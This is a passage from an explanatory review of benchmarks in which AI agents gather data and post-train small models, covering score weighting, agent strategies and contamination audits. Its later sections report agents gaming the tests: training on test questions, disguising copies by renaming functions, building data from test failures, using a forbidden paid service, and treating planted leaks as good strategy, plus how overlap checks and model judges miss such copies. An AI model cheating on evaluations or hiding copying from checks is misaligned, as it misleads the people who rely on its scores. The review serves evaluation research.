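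The average lead of 3 points is less certain than the reported statistical significance implies. Chen and colleagues count the nine combinations of subject and model separately and find that AgenticDS's lead over each rival is significant. But the three models in a subject train on the same search results, and each method searched only once per subject. If the three subjects are the units instead, even a win in all of them could not be significant, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Repeated searches on many more requests would give a better estimate.

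### How closely relevance tracks training value

Chen and colleagues conclude that better ranking produces better models. AgenticDS supports this, since it came first on both measures, but the other four methods don't. Hybrid search had the lowest NDCG@10 of the five and the second-best training result. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and falls to −0.2 without AgenticDS. Five methods are too few for either figure to mean much, and no two of the other four have significantly different training results in statistical terms. The training scores also come from three requests, compared with 200 for the relevance scores.

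The results were similar when Chen and colleagues removed parts of AgenticDS. Removing the links lowered NDCG@10 by 0.084 but barely changed the training result (up 0.1 points). Removing the sample records lowered NDCG@10 by only 0.017, yet the training result fell by 1.4 points. Samples plausibly matter more for training because they reveal wrong labels and poor answers that a description can hide. However, none of the training changes was as large as two standard errors.

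In DatasetResearch, the datasets found by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 5.7 and 5.5 out of 10 for how well they matched the reference descriptions, but models trained on them performed very differently. The generated datasets matched the descriptions much better, perhaps partly because o3 wrote the requests, generated the data to fit them and rated the match.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that a training set's perplexity predicted the gain from training better than its similarity in meaning to the test did. Perplexity measures how poorly the base model predicts the text, and datasets with lower perplexity tended to help more. Subject still mattered, since mathematics data helped on mathematics tests and code data helped on coding tests.

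Newer agents also find it hard to predict which data will help in training. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents inspect a fixed pool of examples and run the base model on it, but not train the model. Each agent picked five groups from the pool and ranked them by how much it expected each to help. The top-ranked groups beat random selection by 0.35 to 1.78 points on a tool-use test, but the differences ranged from −0.55 to +0.99 on a test of command-line work. GPT-6 Astra identified the best of its five groups in all three tool-use runs but in only one of three command-line runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that good examples may add little if the model has already learned what they teach.

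A relevance score is still useful for ruling out datasets on the wrong subject or with an unusable licence, which would take a lot of compute to discover by training. It is much less reliable for choosing between plausible datasets. HuDS-Bench has thousands of graded pairs, so researchers could test this by training the same small model separately on a sample of datasets from each grade. If grade 2 datasets usually produced better models than grade 1 datasets for the same request, search benchmarks could skip most of the training. If the results overlapped heavily, a search agent would need to run small training experiments before choosing.

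## End-to-end tasks with no training data supplied

In PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026, the agent searches for data and trains a model in a single run. It can download a dataset, train on it, check the result and look for better data while time remains.

### The task

In each run, the agent gets one of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B) and the name of one target test. It has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU and unrestricted internet access. Its workspace contains common training software and a script that runs the target test, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

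There are seven target tests, which makes 28 combinations of model and test:

- AIME 2025 (competition mathematics)
- GSM8K (school-level word problems)
- GPQA (graduate-level science)
- HumanEval (short Python functions)
- BFCL (function calling)
- ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing)
- HealthBench-Easy (conversations about health)

A language model grades the writing and health tests, and the other five have answers that a program can check.

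The agent may read the test questions but may not train on them or change the test script. Afterwards, another language model reads the code from each run, and any run it judges to have broken the rules gets the base model's score.

The script lets the agent run its model on the target test any number of times, and the agent can use the results to choose which version to submit. The final grade is therefore partly an in-loop score, although Rank and colleagues describe the test set as held out because the agent is not allowed to train on it. This matters most for AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

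### How seven scores become one

PostTrainBench first averages an agent's scores on each test over the four base models. It then combines the seven results, using a weight for each test i that depends on how much ordinary post-training improves the score:

w_i = 1 / (instruct_i − base_i)

Here base_i is the average score of the four base models, and instruct_i is the average score of the official versions, which the models' developers post-trained. Dividing each weight by the sum of all seven makes the weights add up to 1.

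The official versions score 83.5 points higher than the base models on function calling (85.0% against 1.5%) and 27.5 points higher on AIME (29.2% against 1.7%). The formula therefore gives AIME a weight of 0.2265 and function calling a weight of 0.0746, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

The weighted average in effect measures how much of the distance to the official versions an agent covers, with each test counting equally. An agent that matched the official versions on AIME would add 27.5 × 0.2265 = 6.2 points to its average, and matching them in function calling would add 83.5 × 0.0746 = 6.2 points. The result is the same for every test because the weight cancels out the size of the gain.

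An easy gain can therefore raise the overall average a lot if it covers much of the distance. On GPQA, a set of science questions, random guessing would score 25%, but the base models average 8.5% because many of their replies contain no valid answer. A model that learned only to reply with a random option would add 3.7 points to the overall average.

### The first results

In the first results, the best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Agents were already improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before the benchmark, scored 9.9%.

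The table also shows the base models' scores when their instructions include a few solved examples. The last column shows Opus 4.6's gain over the base models on each test, multiplied by that test's weight.

| Test | Base models | Base models with examples | Opus 4.6 | Official versions | Points added to Opus 4.6's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 0.7 |
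| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 0.6 |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 5.6 |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 1.9 |
| Health | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 1.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 15.7 |

Function calling has the smallest weight but accounts for more than a third of Opus 4.6's gain, and it also decided first place. GPT-5.2 came third with an average of 21.4%, 1.8 points behind Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that gap comes from function calling, where GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%.

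Agents could beat the official versions at function calling. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven in both directions. Official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours, but it has to produce an assistant that is good at many things, while the agent trains the model for one test.

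### Answer format and knowledge

A base model often fails a test because its answer is in the wrong format. PostTrainBench puts each question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply, and a base model has had little training on such templates. It may be able to answer correctly but still produce output that the grading program can't read.

When Rank and colleagues removed the chat template and showed the base models a few solved problems, the models' average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. That is two-thirds of the improvement that Opus 4.6 achieved in up to ten hours.

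The comparison is even less favourable to the agent when function calling is excluded. On the other six tests, the untrained models with examples contribute 18.0 points to the weighted average and the models Opus 4.6 trained contribute 17.5, so the best agent of March 2026 did no better overall on those tests than pasting a few examples into the prompt. Opus 4.6's GPQA score of 25.5% is about what guessing would give, yet it accounts for almost a quarter of the total gain.

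The first results are weak evidence that agents could find data containing new knowledge, because much of the gain could be had by teaching the model to answer in the right form, and almost any tidy set of questions and answers would do that. The agent may still have taught the models something, since examples might have raised the trained model's score too. A model that can answer without examples in its prompt is also more convenient to use.

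Rank and colleagues expected this kind of training to take agents to around 30%. They thought approaching 50% would probably require agents to learn from stronger models, use reinforcement learning or invent new methods.

### Scores since March 2026

Newer agents have made gains much larger than a change of format can explain. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported results for several of them on SmolLM3-3B, one of the four base models. The table compares three of these agents with the untrained model given examples, using the benchmark's weights for the averages.

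| Test | Base model with examples | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.0% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 3.2% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 28.5% | 49.2% |
| Function calling | 0.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| GPQA | 13.2% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 16.1% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 52.9% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Health | 10.2% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 34.9% | 29.6% |
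| HumanEval | 32.4% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 58.9% | 70.1% |
| Weighted average | 14.9% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beat the untrained model prompted with examples on all seven tests, usually by a wide margin. Its average is now about 8 points below the official version's, and creative writing and AIME account for most of the difference. Two of the agents did better than the official version in health conversations.

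Function calling still strongly affects the ranking. The model Kimi K3 trained scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 93.5%, a difference worth 7.0 points on the average. Kimi K3 trails by 6.2 points overall, so it was slightly ahead on the other six tests combined. The zero may be weak evidence about its choice of data, because the base model also scores 0% and PostTrainBench uses the base model's score when a run fails.

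### A run with too much data

In the HumanEval run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 ran out of time while training Gemma-3-4B on 203,178 examples, then cut the set to 20,000 and later used 30,000. Rank and colleagues' published timings show how data work and training had to share the same ten hours.

Gathering the data was quick. When the first training run timed out, the agent had used about 6 hours and 3 minutes, and 5 hours and 43 minutes of that was training. It had spent only about 20 minutes checking the machine, testing the base model, searching for datasets, writing the filter against test questions and preparing the program.

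The run was limited to ten hours, but the agent's training job would have taken almost 15. The progress display showed 9,646 of 25,398 steps completed, with an estimated nine hours remaining. A timing test at the start would have revealed the problem in a few minutes, and the agent could have chosen a smaller training set or a faster recipe.

Each step covered 16 examples, so the failed attempt had processed about 154,000 without finishing its first pass over the data. The agent started again with a smaller set, and its final, successful attempt made two passes over 30,000 examples, or 60,000 in total. The failed attempt had done more than twice as much training as the successful one.

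The model solved 28.7% of the agent's 150 check problems after one pass over 20,000 examples, and 37.3%, or 13 more problems, after two passes over 30,000. Both the amount of data and the number of passes changed, so it's impossible to tell from this run which helped.

Many other agents left time unused. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, agents reached about 10 to 12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. An agent that stops early gives up time it could have used to look for better data or train for longer.

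### What the agents chose to do

Every agent in the first results relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning.

The agents put most of their effort into revising the data and training settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training program for each task, changing the examples, their format or settings such as the learning rate. GPT-5.3 Codex usually wrote one or two.

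Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They define a strategy as the combination of training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages. They call everything else execution, including bug fixes, data formatting and settings.

The agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of transitions from one training run to the next (74 of 3,557). Their first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of a model's parameters (71.9% of first choices), while Codex usually began by training only a small set of parameters (89.5%). Even on AIME 2025, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6% of transitions.

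The 2.1% figure shows that agents seldom switched between downloading data and writing their own. They may still have changed datasets more often than that, because Lim and colleagues sort data sources into broad types, such as curated, self-generated and mixed. If an agent replaced one downloaded mathematics dataset with a much better one, the type would stay the same and the change would count as execution. The figure therefore doesn't measure how hard agents looked for a better source of the same type.

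Lim and colleagues use their two categories to divide up the distance between an agent's score and the best possible one:

V* − V(τ) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(τ)]

V* is the best score any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) is the best score possible with the agent's first strategy, and V(τ) is the score the agent achieved. If these were, for example, 80, 65 and 50, the agent would lose 15 points through its strategy and 15 through its execution. The formula is useful for distinguishing these losses, but nobody knows V* or V*(s₁) for a real task, so we can't use it to determine which is larger.

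The paper concludes from its 1,338 runs that agents carry out their plans reliably and are limited mainly by strategy. Its own counts make the claim of reliability doubtful, because only 900 of the runs, about two-thirds, contained a command that was confirmed to have started training.

### Whether the data or the training limits the score

GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, where it barely improved on the base models. It could search the same web in both, so the difference suggests that many agents have trouble with the training before the quality of their data becomes important.

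In *ANDES*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of improvement by adding them one after the other. The agent used the language model GLM-4.7 throughout.

| Set-up | Weighted average | Function calling | GSM8K | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 with OpenCode | 7.5% | 1.5% | 18.8% | 9.5% |
| With a scaffold built for training | 21.6% | 59.3% | 47.2% | 9.7% |
| With the same scaffold and the ANDES data tool | 33.4% | 85.7% | 72.0% | 31.5% |

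The new scaffold added 14.1 points and the data tool added another 11.8, bringing the score to 33.4%. Opus 4.7, a stronger model, scored 28.6% without either.

ANDES writes training data on request. The agent specifies a skill the model needs, the number of examples and the format of the answers. ANDES then chooses situations from a tree of topics, in which preventing information leaks, for example, falls under cybersecurity. Language models write a question and an answer for each situation, criticise the answer and rewrite it. The agent also receives a report on how repetitive the examples are, which it can use to adjust its next request. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average was 30.4% with these reports and 26.8% without them.

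The health scores are the clearest sign that data was limiting the agent. The scaffold alone barely improved them, although it made training work well enough to help greatly on other tests. Adding the data tool more than tripled the score. Without the tool, the agent could evidently train a model, but not on examples that taught it to hold a good conversation about health.

However, the experiment is a poor test of whether agents can find data. With the scaffold alone, the agent mostly collected existing datasets from sites such as Hugging Face, and ANDES replaced this search with a ready-made system for generating examples. Some of the gain probably came from the knowledge of the language models that wrote those examples. A fairer comparison would give both versions of the agent the same models and let one version work out its own way of generating data.

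The results in *AutoTrainess* (2026) seem at first to point to training instead. Yu, Yin and colleagues gave agents written procedures and tools for preparing data, training, evaluation, and planning with a log of earlier experiments. GPT-5.4's average on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. They then removed one part at a time, using only Qwen3-4B.

| Set-up | Average for Qwen3-4B | Change from the full system |
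|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.6% | – |
| Without the data procedures | 29.1% | −3.5 |
| Without the training procedures | 20.2% | −12.4 |
| Without the evaluation procedures | 24.0% | −8.6 |
| Without planning and the log | 24.1% | −8.5 |
| With none of the four | 26.7% | −5.9 |

Removing the data procedures lowered the average score the least. But the four losses add up to 33 points, while removing everything lowered the score by only 5.9 points, and an agent without the training procedures did worse than one with no help at all. The parts clearly depend on each other, so the size of a loss doesn't show how important that kind of work is. The agent without data procedures lost only advice and could still find and clean data in its own way. It may have needed less advice about data than about training. One failed run in function calling could also move these averages by several points.

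Even the full system scored close to what simple prompting achieves on this model. With a few examples in the prompt and no training, Qwen3-4B scores about 28.7% under the benchmark's weighting, which is higher than GPT-5.4 achieved without the procedures.

Yu and colleagues also counted the agent's actions. With the full system, the agent read dataset contents 725 times and cleaned data 95 times, but looked for new sources only 18 times. Most of the data work in these open-sourcing runs was therefore inspecting and preparing data, much as it is when the dataset comes with the task.

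Early in the ten-hour run, the agent matched its prompts and data format to the test. In the middle, it wrote more of its own examples, with 19 cases in the first two hours and 40 in the next two. Towards the end, it examined the remaining mistakes and added data to correct them. One of its creative writing runs followed this pattern, and its late gains came from narrowing the data to examples of rewriting and style.

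Choosing data that closely resembled the test improved results in 8 of 26 cases, changing the chat template in 7 of 31, and training on pairs of better and worse answers in only 1 of 35. These rates are hard to compare because the agent matched its data to the test early, when almost any sensible change would help, and trained on answer pairs later, when the easy gains were gone.

*FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole job of fine-tuning a language model for specialised fields. Its 13 tasks cover five fields and draw on a shared repository of raw data, which the agent has to turn into training data. This places *FT-Dojo* between the candidate pool and open sourcing. The shared repository reduces the role of search, because agents can't gain an advantage by knowing of a better dataset on the web. Differences in their scores have to come from preparing the data,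 from training or from chance. The benchmark also has a separate held-out evaluation, which PostTrainBench lacks.

Lim and colleagues tested a different explanation, that agents lack practical experience. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a journal of its experiments, a library of advice on training software and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested changes. The base model was Qwen3-1.7B, and each run had ten hours on four GPUs. The last column shows how much of the performance gap between the base model and the official version the agent closed on GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME 2025 combined.

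| Set-up | GSM8K | HumanEval | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.7% | 32.0% | 48.6% |
| With all three aids | 77.3% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Without the journal | 74.5% | 50.2% | 65.5% |
| Without the library | 73.1% | 54.5% | 66.6% |
| Without the second agent | 68.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |

The score on HumanEval almost doubled, but the agent kept its original strategy. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one HumanEval run, it trained 14 versions in a row with supervised fine-tuning. It noted in its journal that this had stopped helping and wrote a program for reinforcement learning, but never ran the program.

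Lim and colleagues had argued from the earlier runs that better execution would bring little further improvement. This experiment suggests otherwise, at least for the two easier tests, because the agent improved a great deal without changing its strategy. The AIME 2025 result fits their argument better, since about 14 million additional tokens of work by the agent yielded only one more correct answer.

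In a last experiment, a person told the agent partway through a run to change strategy. Lim and colleagues compared this agent with a copy that continued alone from the same point with the same time left. The instructed agent did better on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. It could therefore carry out the other strategy when told to, and Lim and colleagues conclude that agents' weakness is deciding to switch. But the person also knew when a switch was worth trying and probably which alternative was promising. Separating the decision from that knowledge would require telling the agent to try something different without saying what.

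## Audits of what agents do when they gather the data

When a benchmark supplies the training data, its organisers can usually keep the test answers somewhere the agent can't reach. In the cactus task, for example, only the grading program has the labels for the test pictures.

Keeping test data away from agents is much harder when they find their own training data, because they need the web and most well-known tests are on it. A PostTrainBench agent can download some of the target tests from Hugging Face, which also hosts many legitimate training sets. The organisers therefore have to forbid training on the tests, then check what each agent leaves behind to work out whether it complied.

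### What the PostTrainBench audit found

Rank and colleagues use a judge that is also an agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex. Its instructions describe the code from each run as a student's work and require separate verdicts on the use of test data and the use of forbidden models.

Among the agents added in early 2026, the audit produced 23 flags for contamination, spread over five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, received none. Rank and colleagues describe four kinds of contamination:

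- *Direct use of test items*: MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA science questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them.
- *Disguised test items*: Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 wrote test questions into their data programs as "synthetic" examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 changed the names of the copied functions but kept their logic, descriptions and tests.
- *Data built from the evaluation*: Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to correct those failures. Kimi K2.5 took the themes and marking criteria from the health test's files and wrote data to match.
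- *Public datasets that contain test items*: Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection of programming examples that includes problems derived from HumanEval.

Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat, but the counts are weak evidence for this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each attempted every task three times, and GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag. That leaves at most ten flags across the 84 runs of the other three agents, which attempted each task once. These agents are much weaker than Opus 4.6, but their combined flag rate could be as high as 12%, close to its 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly as strong as Opus 4.6 and had no flags.

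The judge flagged none of Gemini's 84 runs, which also puts a rough limit on its rate of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the chance of a clean record would be only about 1%. At 3.6%, the chance would still be only about one in twenty, and Opus 4.6 would get about three false flags, far fewer than the 12 it received. This assumes that the judge is equally likely to misread both agents' code. There is no similar limit on how many violations the judge missed, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may make both kinds of error.

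The flags have a large effect on the scores. If each flag belongs to a separate run, eight of Opus 4.6's 12 HumanEval runs received the base model's score as a penalty. If the judge had missed all eight and the copied questions had raised Opus 4.6's HumanEval average to the official versions' 71.5%, its overall average would have been about 28% instead of 23.2%. That difference is larger than the 3.5-point gap between first and fifth place.

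When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. METR detected these attempts at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest average among the newer agents that trained SmolLM3-3B, so that average needs a careful audit too.

### Mistakes and deliberate breaches

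An agent can train on test data by accident. On Hugging Face, the evaluation questions for the function-calling test are in a section labelled "train", which normally marks data that developers may train on. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often missed the problem. In its 12 function-calling runs, Rank and colleagues found violations with three of the four base models.

This looks like an honest mistake, because the GPT agents had written that they wanted to avoid test contamination and the label was misleading. A careful engineer would still have compared a few examples with the evaluation questions and found the overlap.

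Opus 4.6, by contrast, wrote in a comment in one program that its examples were exact copies of two numbered test questions, with the correct answers, which shows that it had identified them as test data. Renaming copied functions is even harder to explain as a mistake, because it makes the copying harder to notice and does nothing to improve the training.

In a third, less clear case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted about two and a half hours into a run that it was not allowed to generate data through OpenAI's paid service. It did so around the seventh hour, after several failed training attempts. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was lost when the scaffold condensed the record of the run, so the agent may no longer have had the rule in its context when it broke it.

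Resetting the score is reasonable in all of these cases, because a model that has trained on the answers has an invalid result whether or not the agent meant to cheat. But the differences between the cases matter a lot to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. A developer could prevent the mislabelled-data error with an overlap check and the forgotten rule with a reminder, but an agent that disguises its copying may also try to get around the check. Rank and colleagues group all these cases as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the task intends, though separate counts would be more useful.

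Mistakes of this kind also affect how we read the benchmark's most striking success, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 89% in function calling with Gemma-3-4B. The run presumably passed the audit, because it kept its score. But this agent often trained on this test, so the result is reliable only if the judge was right about this run.

Agents may also recognise a leak without treating it as a problem. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted leaks in three small prediction tasks that supply the data. In one, the same entities (such as users or devices) appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can look up part of each answer instead of predicting it. A second, hidden test contains only new entities, so the lookup doesn't help. Across seven agents, judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

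In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. But agents that were aware of the shortcut did not always question it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and explicitly questioned it in only 1.1%.

### How much the rules help

*To Train or To Game*, a commentary on PostTrainBench, places much of the blame on the benchmark. It argues that the easiest way to improve the score is often illegitimate, and that resetting flagged runs corrects the problem only afterwards. It also argues that, to the agent, improving the model and gaming the test are not meaningfully different.

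The agents receive written rules and often refer to them. When Prasad and colleagues removed the four rules that forbid specific kinds of cheating, Claude cheated in four of five HumanEval runs. Those four runs scored between 70.1% and 99.4% within two to four hours, compared with 53.0% for a ten-hour run on the same base model under the normal rules. The experiment is small, but it suggests that clear rules prevent a lot of cheating.

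General warnings seem to be less effective. In the tasks with planted leaks, a warning against leakage and duplicates lowered the rate of reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was slightly higher with the warning than without it.

Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to log their experiments in PostTrainBench. Without the rules, agents cheated in two of three runs on GSM8K. When the request for a log was added, they cheated in none of three, and average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. Three runs are too few to show that logging caused the change. A stronger version, in which agents had to judge each experiment's validity as they logged it, made no difference in the planted-leak tasks.

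### When studying the test becomes cheating

Some of the flagged behaviour resembles ordinary engineering. PostTrainBench instructs the agent to make a model excel at a named test. An engineer with that goal would read the test, find out what the model gets wrong and look for data for training the missing skills. Human teams also tailor training data to benchmarks on which they expect to report results.

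The benchmark's rules let the agent read the test questions but not train on them. Neither the agent's instructions nor the judge's cover data written in response to particular failures, but Rank and colleagues list such data as a form of contamination in their audit. An agent could therefore follow the written rules and still be flagged.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule. Its agent also finds its own data for PostTrainBench's tests, but it learns what a test requires from the test's documentation, scoring program and examples outside the evaluation. The agent may write data to correct a model's mistakes, provided the model made them on a separate dataset. The table compares the two sets of rules.

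| What the agent does | PostTrainBench | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on similar public data, such as past exams | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads examples to learn what the test requires | May read the test questions | Reads other examples |
| Uses test scores to choose between trained models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writes data to correct failures | No written rule, but the audit flags data based on test failures | Failures must come from separate data |
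| Trains on copied or reworded test questions | Forbidden | Forbidden |

An agent can still make large gains under the stricter rule, without writing data to fix failed test questions. In a version of the task where one model had to improve on six tests at once, an agent running GPT-5.4 raised Qwen3-1.7B's average to 41.1%, while the best competing system reached 15.4%. Liu and colleagues also gave their agent a prepared training program and a method for choosing the next experiment, so the result doesn't show that the stricter rule helped.

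Prasad and colleagues also take a strict view of cheating. They count two GSM8K runs as cheating, and in one of them the agent inspected the test set and changed its training data based on what it saw.

Training data can teach a skill or just the answers to particular questions. Suppose a model fails a function-calling question because it writes a date in the wrong format. A thousand varied examples with dates would help it with new questions too, while ten near copies of the failed question would mostly help with that question. The files alone may not show which kind of learning occurred, because data can closely resemble a test and still teach something general.

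New questions of the same type would provide better evidence. If the model scored about the same on them, the agent would have taught it the skill. A large drop would mean the agent had fitted the data to the public test, even if it had copied nothing.

Tailoring data is still a problem when human teams do it, so their scores need the same check. The developers of the official versions in PostTrainBench may also have chosen data with these public tests in mind.

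### Changes to the rules and the ranking

PostTrainBench has changed since its first results, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. According to their change log, Rank and colleagues repeated the affected runs for five agents on March 3, 2026, because some agents had edited the chat template. They also added entries in which a person told an agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

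The paper gives two different averages for some agents. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averages 20.2% in one place and 19.7% in another, and Gemini 3 Pro averages 18.3% and 18.1%. The reruns may explain these differences, which are far smaller than the usual spread between runs of about 2.5 points for both agents.

Versions 1.1 (July 2026) and 1.2 (September 2026) introduced stricter rules and three judges, and removed one test. If an agent's average falls from one version to the next, its training may have been worse, the new judges may have rejected more of its runs, or it may have done especially well on the removed test.

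Removing one test can change the ranking even if every run stays the same. The table shows the averages for the first five agents with one test left out and the remaining weights scaled up to add to 1. The two tests are examples, chosen because one dominates the scores and most of Opus 4.6's flags were on the other.

| Agent | All seven tests | Without function calling | Without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
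| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 18.8% | 18.2% |

Excluding function calling moves GPT-5.4 from fourth place to first and leaves only about one point between the five agents. Excluding HumanEval instead keeps Opus 4.6 in first place and increases its lead.

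If the organisers apply new judges to old runs, any change in the scores comes from the judging, whereas rerunning the agents under stricter instructions may change their behaviour and introduces random variation. To separate these causes, the organisers could first recalculate the old scores on the remaining tests, then apply the new judges to the old runs, and finally rerun the agents several times. A change in rank between two published versions combines all these effects, so it is poor evidence that one agent has become better than another.

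### Comparing the defences

An automatic overlap check, like the one in Curation-Bench, is the defence that takes the least effort. Such checks are good at finding exact copies, but Prasad and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrased test questions got past text matching. A narrow check can fail even more easily. The filter that Opus 4.5 wrote in its HumanEval run matched function names, so it would have missed Opus 4.6's renamed copies. A search for long shared passages would probably have caught them, because their descriptions were unchanged.

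DatasetResearch restricts access to its reference data, which prevents agents from downloading it directly. But agents may still find copies elsewhere on the web, and their language models may have memorized some of the data in pretraining. Restricting access is also hard to combine with PostTrainBench's design, where agents run the target test themselves.

Model judges can detect rewritten questions and suspicious comments that text matching would miss. In the planted-leak tasks, judges running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. A third judge, from a different model family, agreed with them on 93.5% and 96.4%. Agreement was much lower on a task with random labels, where there was nothing to learn. One judge flagged 11.7% of those runs and the other flagged 21.0%.

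Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong if they make the same mistakes. These judges also had an easier job than PostTrainBench's, because they were told which leak each task contained and how the agent's solution scored on the hidden test.

Using three judges helps most when their errors are independent. If each judge is independently wrong in 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If all three tend to miss the same kind of paraphrase, the improvement will be much smaller.

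The organisers could also replace the live web with a frozen snapshot. They could then remove known copies of the test once, give every agent the same sources and check exactly which pages an agent used. *FT-Dojo* does some of this on a small scale with a shared repository of raw data. But a snapshot large enough to make searching realistic would almost certainly contain paraphrases of the test and datasets derived from it that the cleaning missed. It would also go out of date, so agents would miss newer data that a person doing the job could use.

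Private tests, or tests written after the data and models were fixed, avoid the need to trace every leak, which may not be in the agent's data at all. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of test questions from GSM8K and MBPP early in 25 billion tokens of further pretraining for small models. They compared these models with clean ones before and after post-training.

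Kocyigit and Yildirim found that post-training can revive contamination that had become dormant. Supervised fine-tuning mainly revived it as memorisation, while reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. An agent could therefore collect clean data, pass every check and still get a higher score because its base model had seen the test. All agents in PostTrainBench start from the same base models, but their training methods could revive this contamination to different degrees.

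The language model inside the agent may also have memorized parts of the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the frontier models the company tested could reproduce original bug fixes used as reference answers in that public software test. An agent built on such a model could write test answers into the training data it prepares without visiting any website.

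A small drop in score on a hidden test doesn't prove that an agent cheated. In BAITBENCH, even solutions that the judges considered honest did slightly worse on the hidden data in about 70% of cases. If a model answers half the questions correctly, its scores on two 150-question tests will often differ by five or six points by chance, and only a gap of more than about 11 points would be clear evidence of a problem. An AIME competition has only 30 problems, so it can reveal only very large drops. The new questions must also be as difficult as the old ones, or an honest model may appear to have cheated.

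| Defence | What it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap check | Exact copies and long shared passages | Paraphrases and derived questions |
| Restricted reference data | Direct downloads | Other copies and the agent's memory |
| Model judge | Disguised copies and signs of intent | Shared blind spots and unclear rules |
| Frozen web snapshot | Known copies, and changes in the web over time | Unnoticed copies and ageing data |
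| Private or later test | Gains that don't carry over to new questions | Small samples and differences in difficulty |

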